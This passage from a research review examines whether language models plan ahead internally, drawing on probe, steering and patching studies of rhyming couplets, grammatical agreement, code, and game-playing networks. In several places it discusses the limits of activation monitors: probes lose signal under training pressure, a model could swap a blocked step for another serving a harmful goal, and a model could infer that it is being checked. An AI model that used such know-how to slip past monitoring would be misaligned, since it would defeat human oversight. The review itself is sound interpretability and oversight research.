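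A probe's success at predicting the rhyme is still weaker evidence of planning than it seems. If the first line ends in "fright", a probe could detect "fright" in the activations and predict "night" because it learned that pairing in its own training. Probes on the last word of the first line performed well from the early layers onward, which suggests that they worked partly in this way. Ma and Rui point out that attention may copy information about that word to the line break without the model later using it there. When they changed the activations at the line break, only Gemma-3-27B switched its rhyme at a substantial rate, although probes had also worked on the largest Qwen and Llama models.

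### Why a readable word may not be a plan

Pochinkov and colleagues define a model as planning at the scale of paragraphs if information about a paragraph can be decoded before the model writes it. This definition makes planning easy to test, but it also counts the model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 as a planner. They acknowledge that a complex enough probe might infer plans the model doesn't have, and that a probe's failure to find a plan doesn't rule one out.

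Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a successful probe had found something the model used. They repeated Dong and colleagues' animal experiment, in which a model reads the first sentence of a story and adds one that introduces an animal. They got similar results on Llama-3-8B, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. F1 penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, and random guessing among four animals would score about 0.25. Two of the Qwen3 models came close to 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

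They then took pairs of prompts that had led to different animals, and replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. If the model had stored its choice of animal there, the story should contain the other prompt's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, and in most cases the animal did not change. Hanna and Ameisen add that the words before the animal rarely prepare for it. In one continuation "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious, so even a stored choice of "fox" would not amount to backward planning.

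The experiment undermines the use of probe results as evidence of planning, but it doesn't prove that the model hadn't already chosen an animal. The replacement affected only one position, and the model could still attend to the rest of the prompt. It could have stored its choice at several positions, or worked it out again from the story when it needed an animal. Hanna and Ameisen accept that a strong effect might require changing several features at once. Dong and colleagues appear not to have published a reply, but their original paper already left open whether the representations they found influence what the model writes.

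### Alarms that do not depend on cause

A probe can help an overseer even if it reads information the model never uses. If activations on the prompt predict that an answer will be wrong, a system can look up facts or ask a person for help, whether the probe has detected a planned mistake or just a difficult question. For some decoders, confidence also predicts accuracy. The best method in *Future Lens* was right 26% of the time when it was less than 30% confident about the token after next, and 95% of the time when it was more than 90% confident.

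Activations can also contain continuations that the model does not choose. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied path-finding problems with more than one correct route. On short problems, the internal states of models trained to predict the next token carried 7.6 times as much information about a correct route the model didn't take as about an unrelated decoy. On long problems, they carried 1.45 times as much. If the same holds for agents, a probe for sabotage could raise an alarm about an option that the model represented but did not choose.

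A probe can also miss the behaviour it is meant to detect. If the signal it reads merely accompanies the behaviour, the signal can disappear while the behaviour continues, for example after the model is updated. Training the model to keep the probe's score low makes this more likely, because the model can lower the score by losing the signal without changing anything else. If the behaviour depended on the representation the probe reads, removing that representation would at least disrupt the behaviour.

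A probe also has to be trained to predict specific outcomes. For each model, Dong and colleagues kept only stories with one of its four most common animals, and trained on many examples of each. An overseer worried about sabotage may have few real examples of it to train on and no complete list of the forms it could take.

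## Intervention studies: changing the hidden plan in rhyming couplets

To find out whether models use the rhyme information that probes detect, researchers change the activations at the end of the first line and let the model finish the poem. If the second line then ends in a different word, that is evidence of forward planning. Evidence of backward planning also requires the words leading up to the new ending to suit it. Researchers largely agree that open models plan forward but disagree about whether they plan backward.

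### The rabbit experiment

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without planning its ending. Features for the rhyme sound and for the line's meaning would then combine at the last moment to favour "rabbit".

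To check, they built an attribution graph, a map of which features increase which others on the way to a given output. Tracing it back from "rabbit" led them to the line break. Features for the sound of "it", active at the end of the first line, activated features at the line break for words that could complete the rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit". These word features supported others that later made the model write "rabbit". At least two candidates were therefore present before the second line began.

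An attribution graph describes a simplified copy of the model, so the mechanism it shows may not be the one the real model uses. Lindsey and colleagues tested the mechanism in Claude itself by pushing some features below zero and activating others. Changing the features for planned words or rhyme sounds at the line break strongly affected the probabilities of the possible last words. They then tried one intervention at each token in turn, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating a "green" feature from a different poem. It affected the last word only when they applied it at the line break.

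The "green" feature is an ordinary feature, active wherever the word "green" appears, even misspelled. The model seems to store a planned word in the same form as a word it has just read. A monitor that detected the feature would therefore also need to check whether the word was already in the text.

To test for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons, which make phrases such as "like a" more likely. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different middle that led to "habit". Maar and colleagues quote one such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit".

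Finally, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "fall", for example, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green." The line no longer rhymed, but it still made sense. If the plan had affected only the last word, the model would more often have added "green" to a line written for a different ending. One published success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

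The 70% figure measures how often an injected plan takes effect, not how often the model plans without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the other poems, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words. They also describe their case studies as successes selected from a larger number of attempts. Such cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not that it is common. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights.

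Anthropic has since examined the same couplet in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, using natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a readable description. The descriptions showed the model planning to end on "rabbit". This method spares readers from interpreting individual features, but they have to trust that the descriptions are accurate. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, warns that the descriptions can contain false claims, and that a recurring theme needs independent confirmation before anyone treats it as a finding.

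### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 models that anyone can download, from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They steered the models with the simple averages of activations described earlier rather than with transcoders, which take a lot of compute to train.

Maar and colleagues worked with ten rhyme families, each a set of words that rhyme, such as "king" and "ring". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. They used 85 of these to compute the steering vectors and 20 for testing. They steered between 20 pairs of families, adding the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For each pair, the model being steered wrote 1,000 second lines.

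With steering, nearly all the models ended the line on the new rhyme about as often as they normally ended it on the correct one. The clear exceptions were the versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B without instruction training, which rhymed poorly even without steering. These results somewhat overstate the effect of steering, because Maar and colleagues chose the layer and position at which it worked best for each model and pair. Even so, steering at one token changed a word several tokens later.

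Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning, in which the model chooses a line's earlier words to lead up to its rhyme. In one example, Gemma2 9B followed a first line ending in "reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They deleted the first line and the word "trick", and had the model complete what remained. If the model had planned backward, its completions should end in "-ick" words more often than by chance. They estimated chance from how often the regenerated words belonged to the other rhyme families.

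All 23 models beat this baseline. Lines written under steering also led to the new rhyme about as reliably as lines written without steering led to the original rhyme. Larger models and instruction-trained models generally scored higher, but Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters do some implicit planning.

Maar and colleagues also investigated how Gemma2 9B carries the rhyme into the second line. Each attention layer contains several heads, which move different information between positions. They steered the model at the line break and looked for points in the second line where steering changed which continuation was more likely. In the brick couplet, "every trick" was more likely without steering, and "sun and rain" was more likely with steering towards "-ain". They then switched steering off, but set the activations of two heads, in layers 30 and 31, to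 the values those heads would have had under steering.

They measured the effect by comparing the model's scores for the first token of each continuation. In the brick couplet, the difference was −2.6 without steering, meaning that "every trick" scored higher, and 5.48 with steering. Patching the two heads gave a difference of 4.61, which recovers (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6), or 89%, of the effect. Across the four couplets they analysed, patching recovered between 59% and 93%. In the couplet with 66% recovery, the model's original ending still scored slightly higher.

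Throughout the second line, these heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they contribute significantly to the next token only at some positions, usually towards the end of the line. So even in a model that stores the rhyme at the line break, the stored rhyme may have little influence on how the second line begins.

Steering towards a specific word worked less well than steering towards a sound. Maar and colleagues gave two models a first line ending in "tight" and steered at the line break to make the second line end in "light" or "night". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models, such as Claude.

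### A late look back in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They had Qwen3-32B write first lines on 43 topics, kept 985 of those lines, and had each smaller model write a second line for each. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or about 80% when they also accepted pairs that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page".

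They then traced the features behind the rhyme in up to 100 successful couplets per model. In the larger models, most of the circuits worked in a similar way. The model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that recognise the last few words of a line of poetry become active and make attention heads attend to the end of the first line. The heads bring the rhyme sound forward, and it stays active until the model writes a rhyming word.

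To test this account, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for an approaching line end by five, starting three tokens into the second line. Models with more than 0.6 billion parameters then rhymed, on average, more than two tokens early. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they reversed the same features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time, though their lines remained fluent.

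To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and activated features from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Since the model rhymes only about 60% of the time without intervention, they accept this as forward planning.

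They then checked whether the new second lines suited the new rhyme. For each couplet, they took one second line written normally and one written under steering, removed the last word from both, and had the model supply it while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line led up to that rhyme better, the model should have produced the rhyme more often after the steered line than after the normal one. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both.

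The researchers also gave the model the line it had written under steering, but without steering the model this time. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so that line did little to prevent the original rhyme. With the original line, the model produced the original rhyme almost every time, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers had selected couplets in which it had rhymed successfully.

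Steering changed the words before the rhyme. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the steered line diverged from the original earlier than random sampling alone would explain. However, the new words did not make the new rhyme noticeably more likely, so a change in the middle of a line is not enough to establish backward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen found one possible exception in a small minority of couplets, where the larger models had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", before they wrote "in the night". These features could plan a short phrase without planning the whole line. The results for the two largest models also leaned slightly towards backward planning, so the researchers describe backward planning as an ability that may be starting to develop.

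### Which position the model reads

Ma and Rui asked where the model gets the rhyme when it writes the second line. They paired first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While the model continued the "fright" version, they replaced its activation at one position and layer with the one from the "fear" version. In one successful case, the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear".

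Researchers intervened at the last word and at the line break, one layer at a time, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. For every layer, they used five pairs of prompts and took 20 samples from each.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the line break began to work, and its success rate peaked at 0.63 in layer 33 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78). By that layer, the model had copied the rhyme to the line break and was using it from there, so changing the original word no longer worked.

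Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which patching the line break often redirected the rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word redirected the rhyme at every layer, while patching the line break had almost no effect. The difference remained when Ma and Rui patched all layers at once. Patching the line break then redirected the rhyme in 67% of samples from Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7% from any other model.

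Ma and Rui traced the copying in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which attend from the line break almost exclusively to the last word. Patching only the information these heads carry from the last word to the line break redirected the rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the best rate they obtained by replacing the whole activation. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 varied from 0.40 to 0.90 between pairs. When they repeated the comparison with steering vectors on a larger set of prompts, the three largest models behaved in the same way.

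A smaller study shows that the choice of where to intervene can easily mislead. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) set out to replicate the rabbit experiment on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, Gemma received a poem that stopped just before the final rhyme word, which was due to rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed features for that sound and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 when the intervention was at any token but the last, and rose to 0.457 when it was at the last.

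The sharp peak resembles the one in Claude, but it occurs at the position immediately before the rhyming word. Changing a feature there can change the word even if the model didn't plan it. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin reports that the line break has no causal effect in these two models and says that the replication covers only the shape of the result.

Jacopin also found that six other methods, including steering vectors and activation patching, never produced the intended word. Maar and colleagues succeeded with such methods, but their test was different. They intervened at the end of the first line and accepted any word with the right sound, while Jacopin applied the methods at the end of the prompt and looked for a particular word.

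### Why the papers disagree

| Study | What it changed | How it tested the words in between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Features for one word, at the line break | Traced the cause of a middle word and rewrote whole lines | The middle changed to suit the new word |
| Maar and colleagues | Average activation for a rhyme family, at the last word or line break | Regenerated the last word without the first line | Above chance in all 23 models |
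| Hanna and Ameisen | Features for a rhyme sound, at the end of the first line | Compared original and steered lines under the same steering | Little difference |
| Ma and Rui | A whole activation, at the last word or line break | No test | Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break |

The studies of open models mostly agree on where the rhyme information sits. Both Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui could redirect Qwen3 and Llama models to a different rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line, but intervening at the line break had little or no effect. Both found that Gemma-3-27B also uses the line break. Maar and colleagues found the same in Gemma2 9B, from a family that Ma and Rui did not test.

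Size cannot be the whole explanation for that difference, since a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model uses the line break and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model does not. Tokenisation cannot be the whole explanation either. Gemma's tokeniser splits a comma and the line break after it into two tokens, where Qwen's and Llama's use one, but the smaller Gemma-3 models have the same split and do not use the line break. Ma and Rui do not identify the cause.

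The central dispute is over backward planning, and the two main tests of it measure different things. Suppose a model has written a second line that ends "bathed in golden" and lacks only its last word. The test by Maar and colleagues leaves out the first line, but "light" is still an obvious choice, so the line does well. In the test by Hanna and Ameisen, the first line is present and steering is already pushing the model towards the new rhyme. The word "golden" may then add little, so the same line could fail this test.

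Regeneration can succeed even if the model never prepared a rhyme, because the subject of a poem can make rhyming words more likely. A first line that ends in "night" will often be about the night, which makes "light" or "bright" more likely in a second line on the same subject. Steering from an unrelated rhyme family reduces this problem but may not remove it, because a vector averaged over words such as "night" and "light" could carry some of their meaning as well as their sound.

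Hanna and Ameisen's negative result has a different problem. They identified rhyme features with a rule that, by their own account, misses many of them, and their steering produced the new rhyme less than half the time. If the steering only partly installed the new plan, the words before the rhyme would change only slightly. The test could therefore miss weak backward planning, though it should have detected the kind that Lindsey and colleagues describe, in which the model restructures a line to fit its ending.

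Neither test shows how early the preparation starts, because both remove only the last word. A model that looked up the rhyme three words before the end could still set it up with "bathed in golden" and do well at regeneration. This possibility fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that Qwen3 looks back late in the line, and the two heads in Gemma2 9B that matter mostly near the end of the line. Cutting the lines off earlier would help distinguish planning a phrase from planning a whole line.

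The difference between Claude and the open models also depends on what the researchers injected. Few lines lead naturally to "rabbit", so a model has to build the sentence around it. An "-ight" sound is easy to satisfy, since the model can write most of the line and then choose among "night", "light", "sight" and many others. A model that stores only the sound therefore has little need to prepare early. The weak results for steering towards "light" or "night" suggest that the open models store mostly the sound.

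The evidence therefore supports forward planning of a rhyme sound in many open models and some preparation for it near the end of the line. It does not support the claim that small models organise whole lines around a chosen word. Only the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku gives direct evidence of such whole-line planning, from one model and partly from selected examples. Hanna and Ameisen found that both forward planning and preparation for the rhyme grow with model size, so their negative result for models with up to 14 billion parameters is little evidence about the much larger models now in use.

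### A plan or a constraint

These studies may show less forward planning than they appear to. A model could write most of the second line without planning its ending, and use the sound of "fright", the last word of the first line, only when choosing the final word. If researchers replaced "fright" with "fear" in that model's activations, it would rhyme with "fear". Redirecting the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line therefore cannot distinguish a model that plans its rhyme in advance from one that chooses it at the end of the second line.

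These interventions mostly work in early layers, which makes the problem worse. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word typically worked in the lower layers. Of the five successful patches that Ma and Rui print, four come from layers 0 to 2. An activation that early contains little more than the word itself, so replacing it is almost the same as editing the prompt. We would already expect a model to write a different rhyme after a different first line.

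This could still be called planning, since a stored "-ight" sound meets Maar and colleagues' definition of forward planning, and we would normally say a person has a plan even if it came from an instruction. But this definition counts nearly any use of earlier text as forward planning, including when a model reads "answer in French" and later writes a French word. The case for planning therefore depends mostly on the test for backward planning, where the evidence from open models is weakest.

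Ma and Rui's terms are unclear on the same point. They define a planning site as a position where replacing an activation redirects the rhyme. The last word would meet that definition in almost every model they tested, yet they describe those models as merely conditioning on the word and treat the line break in Gemma-3-27B as the interesting case. The line break is better evidence of planning because it has no sound of its own, so the model must have put the rhyme information there. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night" and on the line break after a first line ending in such a word, but not on the break after the second line, when the rhyme is complete.

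Five heads in Gemma-3-27B copy the rhyme sound from one position to the next, but this only stores a constraint, and the model could still wait until the end of the line to choose a word. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that an inserted activation might influence the model at a position it does not normally rely on. The "rabbit" example is stronger evidence of planning, because the word appears nowhere in the prompt and "habit" would have rhymed equally well. The model had represented a specific option that the text did not determine, and the middle of the line depended on it.

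This distinction matters to an overseer because a constraint is usually visible in the text. Anyone who reads the first line of a couplet knows what sound the second should end with, so reading that sound from the activations adds almost nothing. The overseer cannot tell from the text which of several permitted endings the model will choose. In the open models, that choice may not be settled until a few tokens before the end, which would leave little time to act on an activation monitor's output. The position to monitor also varies between models, and a monitor trained on the line break in Gemma-3-27B would be reading a position that Llama-3.1-70B does not use.

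Even if an overseer found the right feature, suppressing it might not prevent the outcome. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", Claude switched to another rhyme, "habit", and wrote a different line ending in it. A model with a harmful goal could likewise replace a blocked step with another that served the same goal, and the monitor would have to recognise that one too.

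## Intervention studies: hidden plans outside poetry

Planning for a rhyme may involve only storing a sound from the first line. Hanna and Ameisen also looked for planning in ordinary sentences, where an earlier word has to agree with a later word that doesn't appear in the prompt.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's main test uses prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" to suit "accountant". They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 that call for "a" and 105 that call for "an". They put one completed example before each description because without it the models often wrote something other than an article.

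All the Qwen3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. That proves little, since a model that always writes "a" would score 100% on those cases. On the cases that needed "an", the two smallest models always failed, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes succeeded, and the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded more than 80% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, the mid-sized models usually wrote the expected noun, so they did not fail for lack of vocabulary.

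Transcoders revealed features for "accountant" that were already active at "is", the last word of the prompt. To test whether these planned-word features influenced the choice between "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in cases the model had got right, which made the correct "an" less likely. In cases the model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely. Boosting random features did not help.

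Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models apparently have the connection from the noun to the article but often fail to activate the noun in time. When they failed on an "an" case, far fewer planned-word features were active than when they succeeded.

The interventions had almost no effect on cases that needed "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features matter mainly when the model has to go against its usual choice. If so, switching off a plan may have no visible effect when the model would have taken the same step by default. An overseer who relied on such a test could miss a plan whose early steps look like routine behaviour.

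### Is "accountant" simply linked to "an"?

The vector that an "accountant" feature adds to the activations might directly raise the probability of "an", because "an" often comes before "accountant". This simpler effect would give the model the right article without any step that selects an article to suit the noun.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, which left only the direct route. Zeroing the planned-word features did less harm than before, and boosting them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect therefore passed through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

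They also boosted the planned-word features in unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put an article before it. This is further evidence against a direct link, and it suggests that activating a word's features is not enough to make a model prepare for that word, because the preparation also depends on the context.

Another objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word split into two tokens, so that choosing "an" just starts writing that unit. Hanna and Ameisen answer this with a task in which the two words don't form a natural unit.

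### Verbs, genders and measure words

The second task uses prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which the model should continue with "is 1". The verb is singular only when the answer is 1, so the model has to do the subtraction before it can choose between "is" and "are".

| Qwen3 model | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Fails |
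| 4 billion | Sometimes | Just below chance |
| 8 billion | Sometimes | Always |
| 14 billion | More than 80% | Always |

Outputs like "there are 1 dog" show that the smaller models could do the arithmetic but did not use the answer to choose the verb. Zeroing and boosting the features for the upcoming number again changed the verb, but only in cases that needed "is".

A verb already in the text could also override the answer the larger models would otherwise have given. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied "is" in cases where several animals remained, the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters tended to write "1", which is grammatical but arithmetically wrong. Smaller models still wrote the correct number.

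The Spanish version did not work nearly as well. After a description of an octopus, the model must write "el" because "pulpo" is masculine. No model wrote the feminine "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. Features for the coming noun were rare, and changing them had little effect. They responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. The researchers suspect that Qwen3 is not good enough at Spanish.

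In Chinese, a measure word comes between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the noun determines which measure word is correct. Hanna and Ameisen used ten prompts and replaced the features for one upcoming noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. The direct route alone produced about half of this effect, so a simple link between noun and measure word explains more here than for "an".

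Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn planning piecemeal rather than as a general ability, starting with cases that are common and matter most for predicting text. A model that passes the article test may therefore fail a similar test in another language.

### Steering ordinary prose

To choose an article or verb, the model needs to look only one or two words ahead. To test slightly longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen boosted features from their couplet study while the models continued short fragments of children's stories. These features promote a particular word, such as "night", before the model writes it. In one story, a girl sees a cat and starts to follow it. With the "night" features boosted, she sees "a cat in the night". Boosting the "dream" features produced phrases such as "recurring dream".

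A continuation counted as planned if it contained the chosen word, made sense up to that word, and had earlier words that prepared for it. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of continuations met all three conditions. The rate rose with model size, but the result is sensitive to steering strength, and too much steering made models write the word where it didn't fit. The researchers judged by eye whether earlier words prepared for the chosen word, and they describe their uncertainty as high. At best, this is evidence that models can plan a short phrase.

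### Answers to questions in 23 models

Maar and colleagues ran a similar article test on the 23 open models from their rhyme study. They chose 20 nouns and paired those that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". They built the steering vectors as they had for rhymes, but used 13 questions per noun that suggest that noun as the answer. They again steered at a single token, here near the end of a new question.

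In all 23 models, steering made the target noun more common in the answers and shifted the articles to match. When Maar and colleagues steered from "eye" towards "heart", for instance, "an" became rarer and "a" more common. The effect on the noun was modest when the question strongly suggested the other answer, and larger when either noun fit. They think the planned answer is probably spread over several positions, so changing one token replaces only part of it.

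The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence of planning. The vector is an average over questions about hearts, so it also represents their subject, and steering with it may change what the question seems to be about rather than an answer the model has already chosen. Steering might also change only the article, which would then make a matching noun more likely.

Maar and colleagues checked the second possibility with verbs, using Gemma3 27B and questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" On this question, steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1". The steering vector must therefore have affected the number as well as the verb.

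Steering usually worked less well than in this example. Across the test questions, steering from "3" to "1" changed the number in only 9% of cases. Steering from "1" to "3" never changed the number but changed the verb in 53% of cases, so in that direction the vector seems to have affected the grammar without replacing the planned answer.

Maar and colleagues also found that rhymes and answers use different circuits. The two attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma2 9B contribute little to its answers, which depend more on a head in layer 39 and on the last MLP layers. A monitor built around the rhyme circuit would therefore probably miss a planned answer, even in the same model.

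### Planning and improvising in code

In the studies above, the researchers know which word the model should prepare for. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tried to find planned tokens without choosing them in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their input activations instead of imitating a layer.

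Under their criteria, a model is planning for a later token if one of its features meets two conditions at an earlier position:

- Future-token encoding: the vector that the feature adds to the activations, if converted directly into scores for output tokens, ranks the later token near the top.
- Precursor influence: suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later token, and removes the later token from the output.

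If a feature encodes a token but affects the output only immediately before that token, the model is improvising. Nainani and colleagues draw no conclusion if the token already appears in the prompt or if suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

The researchers studied Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each. A text of 100 tokens therefore gives more than 40 million combinations of feature and position, which would take too long to test one by one. So they began with the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that best explained the model's next token, and suppressed related features in groups.

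On the "grab it" couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" without meeting the criteria for planning at any point. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, when features for its sound and for compulsion, as in "had to", combined to select it. This is the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude. The result comes from a single prompt, and it doesn't directly contradict the rhyme results of Maar and colleagues, because they looked for a stored sound rather than a specific word.

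Nainani and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B on 60 short Python problems that it could solve. They classified the model as planning on 13 problems and improvising on 11, and reached neither conclusion on the other 36. They found no clear rule for when it planned or improvised, and it sometimes switched between the two within one program.

In one problem, the model had to write a function that sorts pairs by their second element. It wrote "sorted(marks", then a comma, and eight tokens later the "1" that selects the second element. A feature that promotes "1" was active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. They conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1".

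Another possible explanation for the comma is that the feature directly promotes commas as well as "1". Suppressing it would then remove the comma, and without the comma the model would have no reason to write "1". Both criteria would be met without any planning. Hanna and Ameisen's control, which blocks all but the direct route, could help distinguish these explanations, but Nainani and colleagues report no such test.

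Another example raises more serious doubts. For a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the model uses the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for "2", it switched to a recursive method that gave wrong answers. If these features encode a plan, it seems to determine the choice of algorithm, which would make it closer to a strategy than anything in the couplet studies. But they trace the plan back to the word "find" in the opening instruction to write a function to find the number. The model had not yet read what it was supposed to find, so the feature cannot represent a plan for this formula there.

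Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that pass their test have several unrelated meanings, and that often only one of the ten tokens a feature promotes appears later. Tokens such as "1" and "2" are also so common in code that some matches will be accidental.

They then gave the same problems to the base model, which has had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had been spread at random over the 24 problems, the chance of all six being planning problems would be about 1.3%, but the planning problems may have been harder.

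In some failures, the base model seemed to plan for the wrong token. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote the correct formula once the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning without creating it. Hanna and Ameisen got mixed results when they compared the two types of model. Base Qwen3 models were slightly better at choosing "an", while instruction-tuned ones were much better at choosing "is".

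Nainani and colleagues' method requires the tokens the model eventually wrote, so it works only after the fact. They suggest that a live version could look for features that promote tokens absent from the prompt. A monitor would still have to rerun the model with each candidate feature suppressed to find out which ones affected the output.

### Hidden steps that are not plans

A model can also work out an intermediate step in its activations without planning any later output. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin" without ever writing "Texas". Their attribution graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

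Swapping the "Texas" features for "California" ones made the model answer "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it uses the state as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. Suppressing the "Dallas" features alone weakened "Texas" but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model then named other state capitals. When the "capital" features alone were suppressed, the model no longer answered with a capital, though "Texas" was largely unaffected. The model also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so it appears to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

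The model's use of "Texas" to reach "Austin" is hidden reasoning because the text doesn't contain that step. It is not latent planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because the model needs "Texas" to produce its next token and won't write it later. The model does write "Austin", but as the very next token, so there are no words in between that it could choose to lead up to it.

Hidden reasoning can produce a plan. In the task with the dogs, the model subtracts 4 from 5 without writing the calculation, which is hidden reasoning. It then plans by using the result to choose "is" before it writes "1". A model could also infer, without writing it down, that its work is about to be checked, and choose its next several actions based on that.

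An overseer may care about both missing steps and plans, but they call for different monitoring. A missing step such as "Texas" matters if the overseer wants to know why the model gave an answer, which the overseer can already see. Finding a plan may alert the overseer to something that hasn't happened yet.

### Search inside game-playing networks

Networks trained on games provide clearer evidence of looking several steps ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The engine normally searches through possible moves, but they removed the search and had the network choose a move in one forward pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve but a weaker one could not.

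The network treats each square of the board like a token. Jenner and colleagues changed its activations at the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. This reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would lower a 50% probability to 13%. A probe could also predict the second move with 92% accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play. However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences can override this look-ahead when it chooses a move.

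In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game or search procedure. Using probes, the researchers could read the routes it intended to take. The agent extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and revised them when they proved blocked. When the researchers added vectors for a longer route to the agent's activations, it walked the longer route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, and pushed a box along a longer route in 56% to 81%.

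These studies show that training can produce internal search that nobody programmed, but not that language models learn to search this way. Both games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the board makes it obvious where to look for each future move. Most text has no single best continuation and no position reserved for a word that the model will write later.

The training was also more favourable to search. The chess network learned from moves that an earlier version had found with explicit search. The Sokoban agent practised one game for 250 million steps, and its network runs three rounds of computation before every move. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour looking ahead more than most tasks do, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

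### How far the plans extend

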